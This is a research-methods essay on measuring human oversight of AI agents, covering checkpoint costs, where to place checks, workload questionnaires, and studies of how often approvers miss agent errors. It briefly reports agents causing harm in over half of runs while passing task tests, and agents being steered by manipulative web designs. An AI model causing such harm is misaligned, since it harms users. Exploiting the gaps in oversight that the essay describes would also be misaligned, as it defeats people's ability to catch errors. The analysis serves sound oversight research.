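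*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests checking the distribution of approval times, how often approvers edit or reject proposals, and how many harmless but wrong proposals they catch when testers plant them. The distribution is more informative than the average. Ten approvals that average 9 seconds might take 9 seconds each, or nine might take 2 seconds and one 72. The second pattern is good practice if the 72-second approval was for a deletion and the others were for renames. Only the planted proposals measure how often approvers catch errors, and a study should report that rate alongside the approver's time.

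### From minutes to money

El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a model for estimating the cost of software projects in which agents do much of the work. Its human part has two equations, given here for a single task:

review cost = *K* × *D* × *W*

rework cost = *r* × *R* × *W*

*K* is the number of checkpoints, *D* is the hours per checkpoint, and *W* is the reviewer's hourly cost. The reviewer rejects a share *r* of outputs, and *R* is the hours of human rework per rejected output.

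In one of El-Ramly's illustrations, a reviewer who costs $30 an hour spends ten minutes at a single checkpoint, which comes to $5.01 after rounding. The reviewer rejects 15% of outputs, and each rejection takes 20 minutes to fix, adding 0.15 × 0.333 × $30 = $1.50. The human time costs $6.51 in total, and the language model costs $0.38. In a harder task, a reviewer who costs $50 an hour spends an hour on review and rejects 45% of outputs, and each rejection takes three hours to rework. The human time then costs $50 + $67.50 = $117.50, and the language model costs $35.48. These inputs are assumptions, and El-Ramly has not yet tested the cost model on real projects.

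The equations also apply to the invented study if repair counts as effort and harmed tasks take the place of rejected outputs. At $30 an hour, arm B's approvals take 20 × 9 seconds = 3 minutes per task, which costs $1.50, and its repairs average 6% × 20 minutes = 1.2 minutes per task, which costs $0.60. Over 200 tasks, the total is $420. Arm A has no approvals, and its repairs average 15% × 20 minutes = 3 minutes per task, which costs $1.50, or $300 in all. Arm B therefore costs $120 more and has 18 fewer harmed tasks, which is $6.67 for each harmed task avoided.

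That price depends heavily on what time *D* includes. If *D* also included 23 seconds of return time per approval, it would be 32 seconds, the approvals would cost $1,067 instead of $300, and each harmed task avoided would cost about $49. The equations also leave out planning, which El-Ramly treats as part of the human role but does not cost separately.

### An expert's minute and a novice's

El-Ramly's model uses one hourly cost for everybody. For projects with a mixed staff, El-Ramly advises taking a weighted average or costing each type of reviewer separately. When two arms use different people, only separate costing is safe. Suppose one arm uses 10 hours of senior staff time at $50 an hour and the other uses 15 hours of junior staff time at $30 an hour. The senior arm costs more, $500 against $450. But the average wage over all 25 hours is $38, and applying it to both arms gives $380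 for the senior arm and $570 for the junior arm, which makes the senior arm look cheaper.

A wage ratio is a reasonable way to convert expert time to novice time in a budget, but a poor way to decide whether two arms received equally good oversight, because wages measure the price of a minute rather than what the approver accomplishes in it. Suppose an expert catches eight of ten harmful actions in ten minutes and a novice catches four. With another ten minutes, the novice might find one or two more, but not the ones that require knowledge the novice lacks. There may be no amount of novice time that replaces the expert's.

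The simplest solution is to draw the approvers for both arms from the same pool and assign them at random, which avoids having to weigh hours of different skill levels against each other. When the arms need different skills by design, as when an expert writes rules for one and a novice clicks approvals in the other, the study should report the hours for each skill level and then the total cost. If one arm takes fewer hours of labour but the other has a lower labour cost, the study should report both results rather than choose one weighting.

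### One approver, several agents

El-Ramly's model assumes that tasks run one after another, but people may want to oversee several at once. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants ran three tasks simultaneously, and many said they would like to leave the agent running while they did something else.

When one person approves actions for several agents at once, adding up the agents' running times counts that person's time more than once. If an approver supervises four agents for an hour, the logs may show four hours of supervised running, but the human effort is at most one hour. Adding up response times also overcounts. If two prompts arrive together and each takes 12 seconds to judge, the approver answers the first after 12 seconds and the second after 24, so the response times total 36 seconds for 24 seconds of work.

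A study can assign reading, deciding and correction time to the agent that caused it, but watching and waiting time may belong to all of them. For example, the hour might contain 12 minutes of direct work on one agent, 6 on each of the other three, and 30 minutes of general watching. Splitting the watching equally gives the first agent 19.5 minutes and the others 13.5 each. Splitting it in proportion to the direct work gives the first agent 24 minutes and the others 12 each. Either method is defensible, since both add up to 60. If the approver did other useful work during those 30 minutes, that time doesn't count as effort on the agents, but the return times do.

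The choice of split affects the comparison only if agents from different arms share an approver. A study should also avoid such sharing because a step-guided agent that prompts constantly takes attention away from whatever else the approver is watching. In the study with three simultaneous tasks, one participant caught a wrong assumption about ticket prices only because they happened to be looking at that task at the right moment. Assigning each approver or each shift to a single arm keeps one arm's prompts from affecting the other's detection rate. The effort statement should include the number of agents per approver, because an hour spread over four agents takes the same labour as an hour spent on one but does not provide the same oversight.

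## Counting and placing checkpoints

Checkpoints are easy to count from an event log. But counts from two studies are comparable only if they cover the same kind of event, and even equal counts can involve very different amounts of work. Placement also matters because a badly placed checkpoint takes the approver's time and prevents little.

### What counts as a checkpoint

At a checkpoint, the agent stops and waits until a person decides whether and how it should continue. If it would eventually continue without an answer, the pause does not count as a checkpoint.

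| Event | Does the agent wait? | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Yes, without limit | The task stays where it is |
| Notification | No | The agent carries on |
| Veto window | For a fixed time | The agent goes ahead |
| Clarifying question | Usually | The agent lacks a fact, and stops or guesses |
| Takeover | Only while the person is in control | The agent keeps control |

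Products don't always use these names. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "notify" tier for medium-risk actions, which is really a veto window because the user has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. Google's coding agent Jules shows the user a plan and an approve button, as a checkpoint would, but a timer eventually approves the plan if the user navigates away, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. A study of such an agent should log how many plans a person approved and how many the timer approved, because only the first number reflects human work.

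*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the person is notified but has no control. A pause just after a deletion can therefore be a checkpoint for the next action but not for the deletion.

An agent asks a clarifying question to get information, such as which of two folders is the archive. Answering takes effort, but the approver's detection rate doesn't apply because there is no proposed action to stop. "Shall I delete the old folder?" is a checkpoint, even though it is worded as a question, because answering yes authorises the deletion.

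In a takeover, the person does part of the work. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singaporean regulator, recommends letting users take control to enter passwords. It also describes setups that let a person take over at any time. These takeovers depend on someone watching, so a study should record them separately from checkpoints, along with the time spent watching.

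Software engineers also use "checkpoint" for a saved state that a program can return to after a failure. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses the word this way. An agent can pass many of these checkpoints without any human work.

### Equal counts and unequal labour

Approvals differ in how much they cover. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems on the market and found that 15 ask for approval during a run. Most of these ask for approval of single commands or calls, but some ask for approval of a whole plan, a set of changes to a file, or wider permissions.

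A single approval can cover many actions. In the automated laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a scientist approves an experimental campaign once, including its objective, method, permitted samples and injection budget. The agent then runs the campaign without further sign-off, while software checks each submission against what the scientist approved. This approval would appear in the log as one checkpoint, just as a single approval to rename a file would.

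The company in the invented study could likewise replace its 20 approvals per task with one approval of a 20-line plan. If the approver spends 9 seconds on each line, the count falls by 95% but the labour is still 3 minutes per task. If the approver skims the plan in 30 seconds, the labour falls from 10 hours to 1.7 over the 200 tasks, but the oversight is weaker. Even a careful approver will miss some errors because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, somebody who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later command. For example, "Archive files older than two years" may be a sensible step even if the command that carries it out names the wrong folder.

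The relation between count and labour is easier to see if each checkpoint has a fixed cost and a reading cost:

approver time per task = *k* × *a* + *n* × *b*

Here *k* is the number of checkpoints, *a* is the time to open and answer a prompt, *n* is the number of actions the approver reads about, and *b* is the reading time per action. Suppose the 9 seconds in the invented study consist of 4 fixed seconds and 5 seconds of reading.

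| Checkpoints per task | Actions covered by each | Approver time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 180 seconds |
| 10 | 2 | 140 seconds |
| 2 | 10 | 108 seconds |
| 1 | 20 | 104 seconds |

Going from 20 checkpoints to 2 reduces the count by 90% but the labour by only 40%. Equal counts can be just as misleading, because two checkpoints take 108 seconds in total if each covers ten actions, but 18 seconds if each covers one.

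Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant shows a similar pattern in real people. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the task. These participants saw 44% fewer prompts than people who reviewed every action, but spent only 16% less time in total (120 seconds against 142). They took 12.0 seconds per prompt instead of 7.9, probably because the model had removed the easy cases. They blocked 53.9% of the actions that went beyond the task, against 59.6% for people who reviewed everything, a difference that chance could explain.

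One click can also cover later actions. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, as IMDA describes it, approval to edit files lasts for the session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a Claude Code user who accepts a plan also chooses how to proceed, with options that include reviewing each edit and letting the agent run unattended for a long time. Two users who each approved one plan may therefore have done very different amounts of work.

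Checkpoints also differ in how much information they show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four interfaces. The simplest was a conventional prompt, and the fullest linked the request to earlier actions and showed their combined consequences. Because every participant had the same number of checkpoints, the researchers measured decision time and workload separately. A study that reports a checkpoint count should also state how many actions each checkpoint covered and what the approver saw.

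### A model of when to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose where to place checks. They first watched eight people use three commercial or open-source agents on five tasks each. Most participants dealt with mistakes in the same order. They confirmed whether the result looked right and, if it did not, diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to change, and it redid the work from that step onwards.

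The model assigns a time to each of these four stages and searches for the schedule with the lowest expected total. Its checks come after the steps they cover, whereas the approvals in arm B of the invented study come before each action. Every schedule includes a check at the end of the task, so a schedule with no other checks is an autonomous run followed by a review.

Let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the probabilities that the agent performs each step correctly, given that everything before it was correct. Once the agent has made a mistake, the model treats every later state as wrong until somebody fixes it. If a person has verified the work up to step *i*, the probability that it is still correct at step *j* is the product of the success probabilities in between:

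*P*(*i*,*j*) = *p*<sub>*i*+1</sub> × *p*<sub>*i*+2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*j*</sub>

The probability that the first mistake falls exactly at step *m* is the probability that all steps before *m* succeed and *m* fails:

*Q*(*m*) = *p*<sub>*i*+1</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*m*−1</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>*m*</sub>)

*T*[*i*,*j*] is the expected time needed to finish the task correctly if the work is verified up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. With the same costs for every step, the recursion is:

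*T*[*i*,*j*] = *c* + *P*(*i*,*j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Here *c* is the time to confirm a state, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, *f* the time to explain the correction, and *r* the time the agent takes to redo one step. *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* onwards with the best choice of next check, and it is zero once the whole task is verified.

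The person always spends effort on the confirmation. If the work is correct, only the later steps remain. If the first mistake was at step *m*, the person inspects each step from the last verified one up to *m* and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The work is then verified only up to step *m* − 1, because the agent could make another mistake in the redone steps.

Zhou and colleagues drop *f* when they compute the schedule. Each mistake needs one correction no matter when somebody finds it, so the total correction time is the same for every schedule.

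### Working the example backwards

The paper illustrates the model with a five-step task whose steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The probability that all five steps succeed is the product of their individual probabilities, about 0.32, so a run without checks would usually fail.

The calculation starts at the end, where there is no choice left to make. If the first four steps are verified, the only possible check is after step 5. The confirmation takes 1 unit. With probability 0.85 the step is correct and nothing remains. With probability 0.15 it is wrong, and the person inspects it (1 unit), the agent redoes it (1 unit), and the situation is the same as before:

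*T*[4,5] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *T*[4,5])

*T*[4,5] appears on both sides of the equation because the second attempt can fail too. Collecting the terms gives 0.85 × *T*[4,5] = 1.3, so *T*[4,5] = 1.3/0.85, or about 1.53.

With three steps verified, the next check can come after step 4 or step 5. The same method gives *T*[3,4] = 2.96 and *T*[3,5] = 2.39, so checking after step 5 is better. Repeating this for two, one and zero verified steps produces the whole schedule. The best first check is after step 2. If the work is correct there, the next check is at the end. If step 2 was the first mistake, only step 1 is verified, and the next check comes after step 3.

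The same recursion can give the human time and agent time that other schedules require. The figures below list the two separately and leave out the agent's first attempt at each step and the time for corrections, because neither depends on the schedule.

| Checks after | Approver confirming and diagnosing | Agent redoing steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 only | 4.96 | 4.72 | 9.68 |
| Steps 2 and 5 | 5.37 | 2.15 | 7.52 |
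| Steps 4 and 5 | 5.49 | 3.58 | 9.07 |
| Every step | 7.64 | 1.32 | 8.96 |

Of two schedules with the same number of checks, the one with a check after step 2 takes 17% less time than the one with a check after step 4. A schedule with two badly placed checks takes slightly longer in total than one with five. The check after step 2 works well because the first two steps are the least reliable, and finding their mistakes early keeps the agent from building on them.

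A single check at the end requires the least human work of any schedule in the table, 4.96 units of the approver's time, but another schedule has the lowest total. The model gives equal weight to a second spent reading and a second spent waiting for the agent. This is reasonable if the person sits and waits, but not if they do something else while the agent works.

### When placement matters

The benefit of choosing where to place checks, beyond choosing how many to use, depends on how much the steps differ in reliability. Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules that placed checks at random, with every step equally likely to be followed by one, and ran each schedule 5,000 times. Total time was high with very few or very many checks and lowest in between. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random schedule, which used the same number of checks. Every step within a simulated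 task was equally reliable, so the model had no weak points to target. When the researchers made four steps in the middle of a task less reliable, the model placed more of its checks there.

The work a check takes also affects how far apart the checks should be. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a similar problem in which software verifies the steps. If each verification takes a fixed amount of work, it is better to cover several steps at a time. If the work rises in proportion to the number of steps covered, verifying every step keeps total work lowest, because ten single-step checks take no more work than one ten-step check and find mistakes sooner. Human checks probably lie between these cases, as in the formula with *a* and *b*. Researchers therefore need to time checks of different sizes before they can determine which spacing is best.

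*RippleCP* offers some independent evidence for placing checkpoints early, although it studies restore points rather than human decisions. Coding agents took an average of 226.5 seconds to recover from a failure by starting over, 108.6 seconds from a point saved after step 1, and 103.3 seconds from one saved after step 2, though these averages come from partly different tasks. *RippleCP* also compared positions for a single restore point on nine three-step tasks, assuming early and late failures were equally likely. The earlier position was best on all nine, because a restore point helps only with failures that happen after it.

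### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their model on 48 people from a university community. The agent was a simulation with fixed speed and planned mistakes, so that luck would not favour either condition. It did three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart in 8 steps, editing an image in 12, and cooking in the video game *Overcooked* in 16.

Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with checks at the points the model chose and once with a check only at the end. The two versions had different content but a mistake at the same position, and the researchers varied the order. Every participant also did one task without a mistake, so they couldn't assume every task had one.

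Tasks took 13.54% less time on average with the chosen checks (228.86 seconds) than with a check only at the end (264.70 seconds). The reduction was 17.44% for shopping, 7.46% for image editing and 15.64% for *Overcooked*. Checks along the way saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. With a late mistake, the earlier checks find nothing, and the agent has little to redo in either condition.

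Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred to check only at the end. Most participants (83%) also agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, but this was their impression, since the experiment measured time, not harm.

The experiment shows that this schedule was faster than a single final check. No condition had the same number of checks in other places, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the positions of the checks. It also had no condition with a check after every step, so it doesn't compare the schedule with the kind of agent in arm B of the invented study. The researchers explain that more conditions would have multiplied the trials, and they used the simulations to compare other schedules.

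### How much of the time was human effort

Averaged over both conditions, the agent's execution took 78% of the measured time. Oversight took the rest, with 13% spent on confirmation and 9% on diagnosis. A 13.54% reduction in total time could therefore occur whether the approver's work increased or decreased.

The paper doesn't report these parts separately for each condition, but it gives enough to estimate them. Diagnosis averaged 21.85 seconds over the two conditions and was 17% shorter with intermediate checks, which implies about 24 seconds with a final check and 20 with intermediate ones. The agent's execution averaged about 193 seconds. If the reported 22% reduction in "redo" time refers to all execution, it fell from about 217 seconds to 169. Confirmation must account for the rest of the totals.

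| Estimated seconds per task | Check only at the end | Intermediate checks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 24 | 40 | +16 |
| Diagnosing | 24 | 20 | −4 |
| Approver time | 48 | 60 | +12 |
| Agent executing | 217 | 169 | −48 |
| Total | 265 | 229 | −36 |

On this estimate, the intermediate checks increased the approver's active time by about a quarter. The assumption about "redo" is reasonable. One pass through the steps took the simulated agent about 147 seconds on average, so if the 22% applied only to repeated steps, it would save about 12 seconds. Confirmation time would then have had to fall to explain the total, but Zhou and colleagues report that it rose.

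Here too, counting confirmations can exaggerate labour. The average confirmation was 38% shorter with intermediate checks because people had fewer steps to consider each time. If total confirmation time rose from 24 seconds to 40, as estimated, people confirmed about 2.7 times as often but spent only about 1.7 times as long confirming.

The 48 seconds of saved execution time count as saved human effort only if the person can't do other work while the agent runs. Participants watched a screen showing that the agent was working. If they could do nothing else, the intermediate checks saved 36 seconds of human effort per task. If a worker could use that time for something else, the checks added 12 seconds of effort, plus the time needed to return to the other work after each interruption. The experiment is therefore good evidence that well-placed checks finish a task sooner, but weak evidence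 that they reduce human effort.

The planted mistakes also favour intermediate checks. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake, and the comparison uses pairs of tasks that both contained one. If each step is between 87.5% and 93% accurate, as the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no mistake. Suppose intermediate checks add 16 seconds to an error-free run, in line with the estimated extra confirmation time. The average saving would be 19 seconds instead of 36 (two-thirds of 36 minus one-third of 16). If fewer than about 31% of runs contained a mistake, the checks would take more time than they saved.

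The model places fewer checks when the agent is more reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when the agent was at most 70% accurate per step, but only one check, at the end, when accuracy was 99%. The model does not account for the possibility that people may become less vigilant at the remaining checks when mistakes are rarer.

### Mistakes that nobody notices or can undo

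The model assumes that a person who looks at a wrong state will recognise it, but in the researchers' own preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a study of 12 people that users often don't notice their own lapses in oversight. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervising an agent on websites had to divide their attention between its written plan and its actions, which made manipulative page designs easier to miss.

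Imperfect detection adds noise to the result and also biases it in favour of careless approvers. Suppose the approver in the five-step example recognises only half of the mistakes at the last step, and accepts the work otherwise. The last cell becomes *T*[4,5] = 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 × (2 + *T*[4,5]), which is about 1.24 instead of 1.53. The careless approver appears 19% more efficient because an accepted mistake takes no time to diagnose or redo. About 8% of tasks now end with an unnoticed mistake, and the model includes no penalty for these mistakes. A comparison of checking schedules therefore has to report the remaining mistakes as well as the time.

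The model also assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. It can replace a wrong item in a shopping cart, but it can't take back a sent message or restore a file after deleting the only copy. If the agent makes a wrong deletion in 15% of runs, a check afterward leaves that rate at 15%, however attentive the approver is. A check beforehand, by an approver who stops 60% of wrong deletions, reduces it to 6%. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests designing agents to prefer reversible actions, such as moving files to a recycle bin. A later check can then still prevent the loss, provided it happens before anyone empties the bin.

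If "correct" means only that the task got done, the model will put no check before a harmful action, even when the agent is highly accurate. An agent that completes 95% of 20-step tasks performs each step correctly about 99.7% of the time if the steps are independent, so the model would probably place only a final check. Yet on the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, agents with about that completion rate caused harm in more than half of the runs while passing the test for the task.

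Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the limits of counting only time and suggest that future versions could require checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's accuracy. IMDA's guidance already bases checkpoints on the consequences of an action. It recommends human approval before irreversible or high-stakes actions, and when an agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. This approach doesn't require estimating how often each step fails, but somebody has to know beforehand which actions can do serious damage.

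In the invented study, suppose two of the 20 actions in each task are deletions, and deletions cause all the harm. Asking for approval only before deletions would take 200 × 2 × 9 seconds, or 1 hour, instead of the 10 hours needed to approve every action. If the approvers were equally good at spotting bad deletions, 12 tasks would still end in harm, the same as in arm B. But if half of the harm that approvals prevent came instead from merging files that only looked like duplicates, approving only deletions would prevent harm in 9 tasks instead of 18, and 21 would end in harm. The company could find out where the harm comes from by running a small pilot with approval at every action and recording which kinds of action the approvers stopped and which did damage after being approved.

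## Measuring cognitive load

Cognitive load is the mental demand that oversight puts on the approver, and neither minutes nor checkpoint counts measure it. Two approvers can each spend three minutes on a task, but comparing file names without hurry is much less demanding than reading unfamiliar commands while requests from other agents pile up.

Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes workload as the burden on a person of doing what a task requires. Load differs from difficulty because it depends on the person as well as the task. Merging two ledgers is equally difficult whoever does it, but it puts more load on a new clerk than on an experienced accountant. Easy work can also be demanding. Hart notes that watching for rare events can produce very high workload because it is boring. An approver who reviews hundreds of harmless renames to catch one bad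 deletion is doing this kind of work.

Time is how long the demand lasts. Fatigue builds up over a shift and remains after the work stops, so how tired an approver is doesn't reliably indicate their current load. Stress is a reaction to threat or pressure, so approving a large payment may be stressful even if the amount and recipient are easy to check.

According to NASA's manual for its workload questionnaire, an earlier version had nine scales, and the developers found that fatigue was irrelevant to workload and that stress overlapped with frustration. Researchers who want to know whether approvers get tired therefore have to ask about tiredness separately, for instance before and after each shift.

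### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, began in aviation and is now a common way to measure workload in many fields. After a task, the person marks a position on each of six scales, which are scored from 0 to 100. For the weighted version, the person also compares all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5.

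weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

raw score = sum of ratings / 6

Suppose an approver in the invented study tries both approving 20 actions separately and carefully reviewing a single 20-line plan, each of which takes three minutes per task. The approver gives one set of weights for both, which the manual allows for versions of the same task.

| Scale (invented ratings) | What the person rates | Weight | 20 separate approvals | One 20-line plan |
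|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 5 | 70 | 85 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the work | 3 | 55 | 25 |
| Performance | Success at the task, from good (0) to poor (100) | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 3 | 50 | 65 |
| Frustration | Feeling irritated, stressed or discouraged | 2 | 65 | 50 |
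| Weighted score | | 15 | 57 | 57 |
| Raw score | | | 46.7 | 44.2 |

For the separate approvals, the weighted sum is 350 + 0 + 165 + 60 + 150 + 130 = 855, and 855/15 = 57. The plan has the same weighted score but more mental demand and less time pressure. Giving approvers longer to answer each prompt might help with the separate approvals but would do little for the plan. A study should therefore report the six ratings as well as the weighted score.

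The performance scale needs care because a low number means the person thinks they did well. NASA warns participants in its instructions that this order has confused some people.

Many researchers skip the weights and use the raw score. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The raw score was more sensitive to differences between conditions in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Either version is defensible, but both arms must use the same one. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) scored the same seven people's ratings both ways and got averages of 51.8 raw and 65.3 weighted. Another ten people, who gave no weights, averaged 50. A study that compared weighted scores in one arm with raw scores in the other could find a 15-point gap that came entirely from the scoring.

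The questionnaire also took a median of 81 seconds without the weights and 156 seconds with them, and people found the longer version more frustrating. In the invented study, a raw questionnaire after each of arm B's 200 tasks would take 4.5 hours, nearly half as long as the approvals. This is research work and doesn't count as human effort, but it could tire the approvers and change how they work. If each of the five approvers filled it in after every ten tasks, the total would be 27 minutes. NASA also reports that people who rated their workload later, while watching a replay of their work, gave ratings close to their original ones.

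A more serious limitation is that the ratings are relative. A person's rating of one task can depend on how hard the previous one was, and people often stretch the scale to fit the tasks in the study. Hart advises giving everyone a common reference experience, and doubts that researchers can yet name a score above which workload is too high. For agent studies, having each approver rate both ways of working, in random order, is safer than comparing ratings from different people.

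Some critics object to the scoring itself. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) examines the index's level of measurement, which determines what arithmetic the ratings can support. The total adds the ratings together, although the step from 20 to 30 on the frustration scale may not be the same size as the step from 70 to 80, or equal to ten points of mental demand. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an expert review of the original scale, notes a test of validity but finds no reported measure of reliability and no test of whether the six scales form a single factor. The scores are still useful for detecting that one way of working feels harder than another, but they are much weaker support for a statement such as "20% more load".

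### Second tasks and physiological signals

A second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, measures how much attention the approver has left over. Suppose they respond in 0.40 seconds when doing nothing else, 0.55 seconds during separate approvals and 0.70 seconds while reviewing a plan. Reviewing the plan then seems to leave less spare attention than separate approvals, even if the approver reports otherwise.

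This interpretation holds only if the approver keeps prioritizing the approvals. Someone who concentrates on the tones will respond quickly but may approve a bad deletion, so the researcher must also measure the detection rate. The choice of second task matters too, because listening for a tone competes less with reading than another reading task would. Because the tones add load, it is better to keep them out of sessions that measure harm. The approver's own work, such as the invoices used to time interruptions, is a less artificial second task, and a rise in errors there also matters to the employer.

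Researchers can record physiological signals without giving participants an extra task or a questionnaire. Pupils widen slightly during mental effort, and an eye tracker can record their size many times a second, so researchers can see load rise and fall within a single approval. But pupils also react to light, so switching from a dark command window to a white web page can change their size more than the decision does. Researchers have to keep the brightness steady or correct for it. Heart rate is similarly hard to interpret because movement, caffeine and anxiety all affect it. A change in either signal can reflect stress or excitement as easily as cognitive load.

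### Load and accuracy when people join in

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how involvement in an agent's work affects the people overseeing it. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The experiment independently varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they controlled each step of the execution. People who controlled the execution could approve the agent's proposed action, ask for a different one or specify one themselves.

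The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its error rate is weak evidence about current agents, but people's reactions to its work are still informative. Each of the 248 participants did the same six tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent's initial plan was flawed for the first three tasks listed and correct for the other three.

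| Human involvement | Participants | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Average execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| Execution only | 64 | 3.8 | 0.53 |
| Planning only | 61 | 3.6 | 0.47 |
| Planning and execution | 60 | 3.7 | 0.56 |

Involvement in planning significantly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Involvement in execution significantly affected effort and how people rated their own performance. Follow-up tests confirmed that involvement in both stages came with higher load. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX only once, after all six tasks, so the ratings can't show which tasks or decisions were demanding. The paper also charts the ratings with significance tests instead of listing the averages, and uses a scale from −7 to 7, which makes the size of the effect hard to compare with other studies.

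The extra load brought no consistent gain in accuracy. "Execution only" is the closest of the four conditions to a step-guided agent, and its accuracy was almost identical to the automatic condition's. Passive approval doesn't explain this result, because the 124 participants who controlled execution specified an action themselves 445 times and gave the agent feedback 254 times, almost one intervention per task.

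The effects went in opposite directions on different tasks, which the averages don't show. On the Japan trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting people control only the execution raised accuracy from 0.06 to 0.23. On the alarm task, people who could edit the plan but not control the execution spent mental effort changing a plan that was already correct, and accuracy fell to 0.75, from 0.95 in the automatic condition.

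The people involved in both stages also took longer, and He and colleagues paid each of them for an extra 10 minutes, or 10 hours across 60 people. Their accuracy was 0.02 higher than in the automatic condition. That is about 7 more correct results over 360 tasks, so each additional correct result would have taken 83 extra minutes. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance, so the true figure could be far higher, or there may be no gain in accuracy. The extra time also complicates the load ratings, because this group may have found each minute more demanding or may just have rated a longer session as harder.

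### Confidence and detection

The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* gives good reason not to rely on approvers' confidence, which is sometimes used as a convenient sign that oversight went well. In the experiment, 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed those checks in the other two. One silent defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, so the study concerns review after the agent has acted, not approval beforehand.

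Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, while average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the participant rated their confidence 4 or 5.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared within one person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on average for the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who generally rated themselves low. This is another reason to have each approver work in both arms if a study relies on self-ratings.

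Visible activity wasn't a good guide either. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In five of those, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant. Participants who fixed a defect spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, although some of the difference must be the time needed to repair the code.

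The physiological measures weren't reliable signs of success either. Across all participants, people who fixed the defect moved their eyes less often, but among the sixteen who fixed one defect and missed one, the rate of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) was higher on the task where they succeeded. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch didn't distinguish success from failure, and mostly showed people becoming calmer over the session. The study also collected NASA-TLX ratings after every task, but the paper gives no results from them. Readers therefore can't tell whether people missed defects because they were overloaded or because they weren't trying hard enough, which would call for opposite remedies.

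Task order may also matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but a study that compares arms should still randomise where the failures occur.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, oversight helped, but people still found it taxing. The 22 participants did 16 web tasks, eight alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a browser. Each task contained a manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. When overseeing the agent, participants watched a recording of it and could pause it, let it continue or skip the rest.

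People who oversaw the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often on 4 and less often on 2. The paper reports an improvement on 14 tasks, which seems to include the ties. On the pre-ticked box task, 80% of people overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of those working alone. With only about 11 people per condition on each task, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

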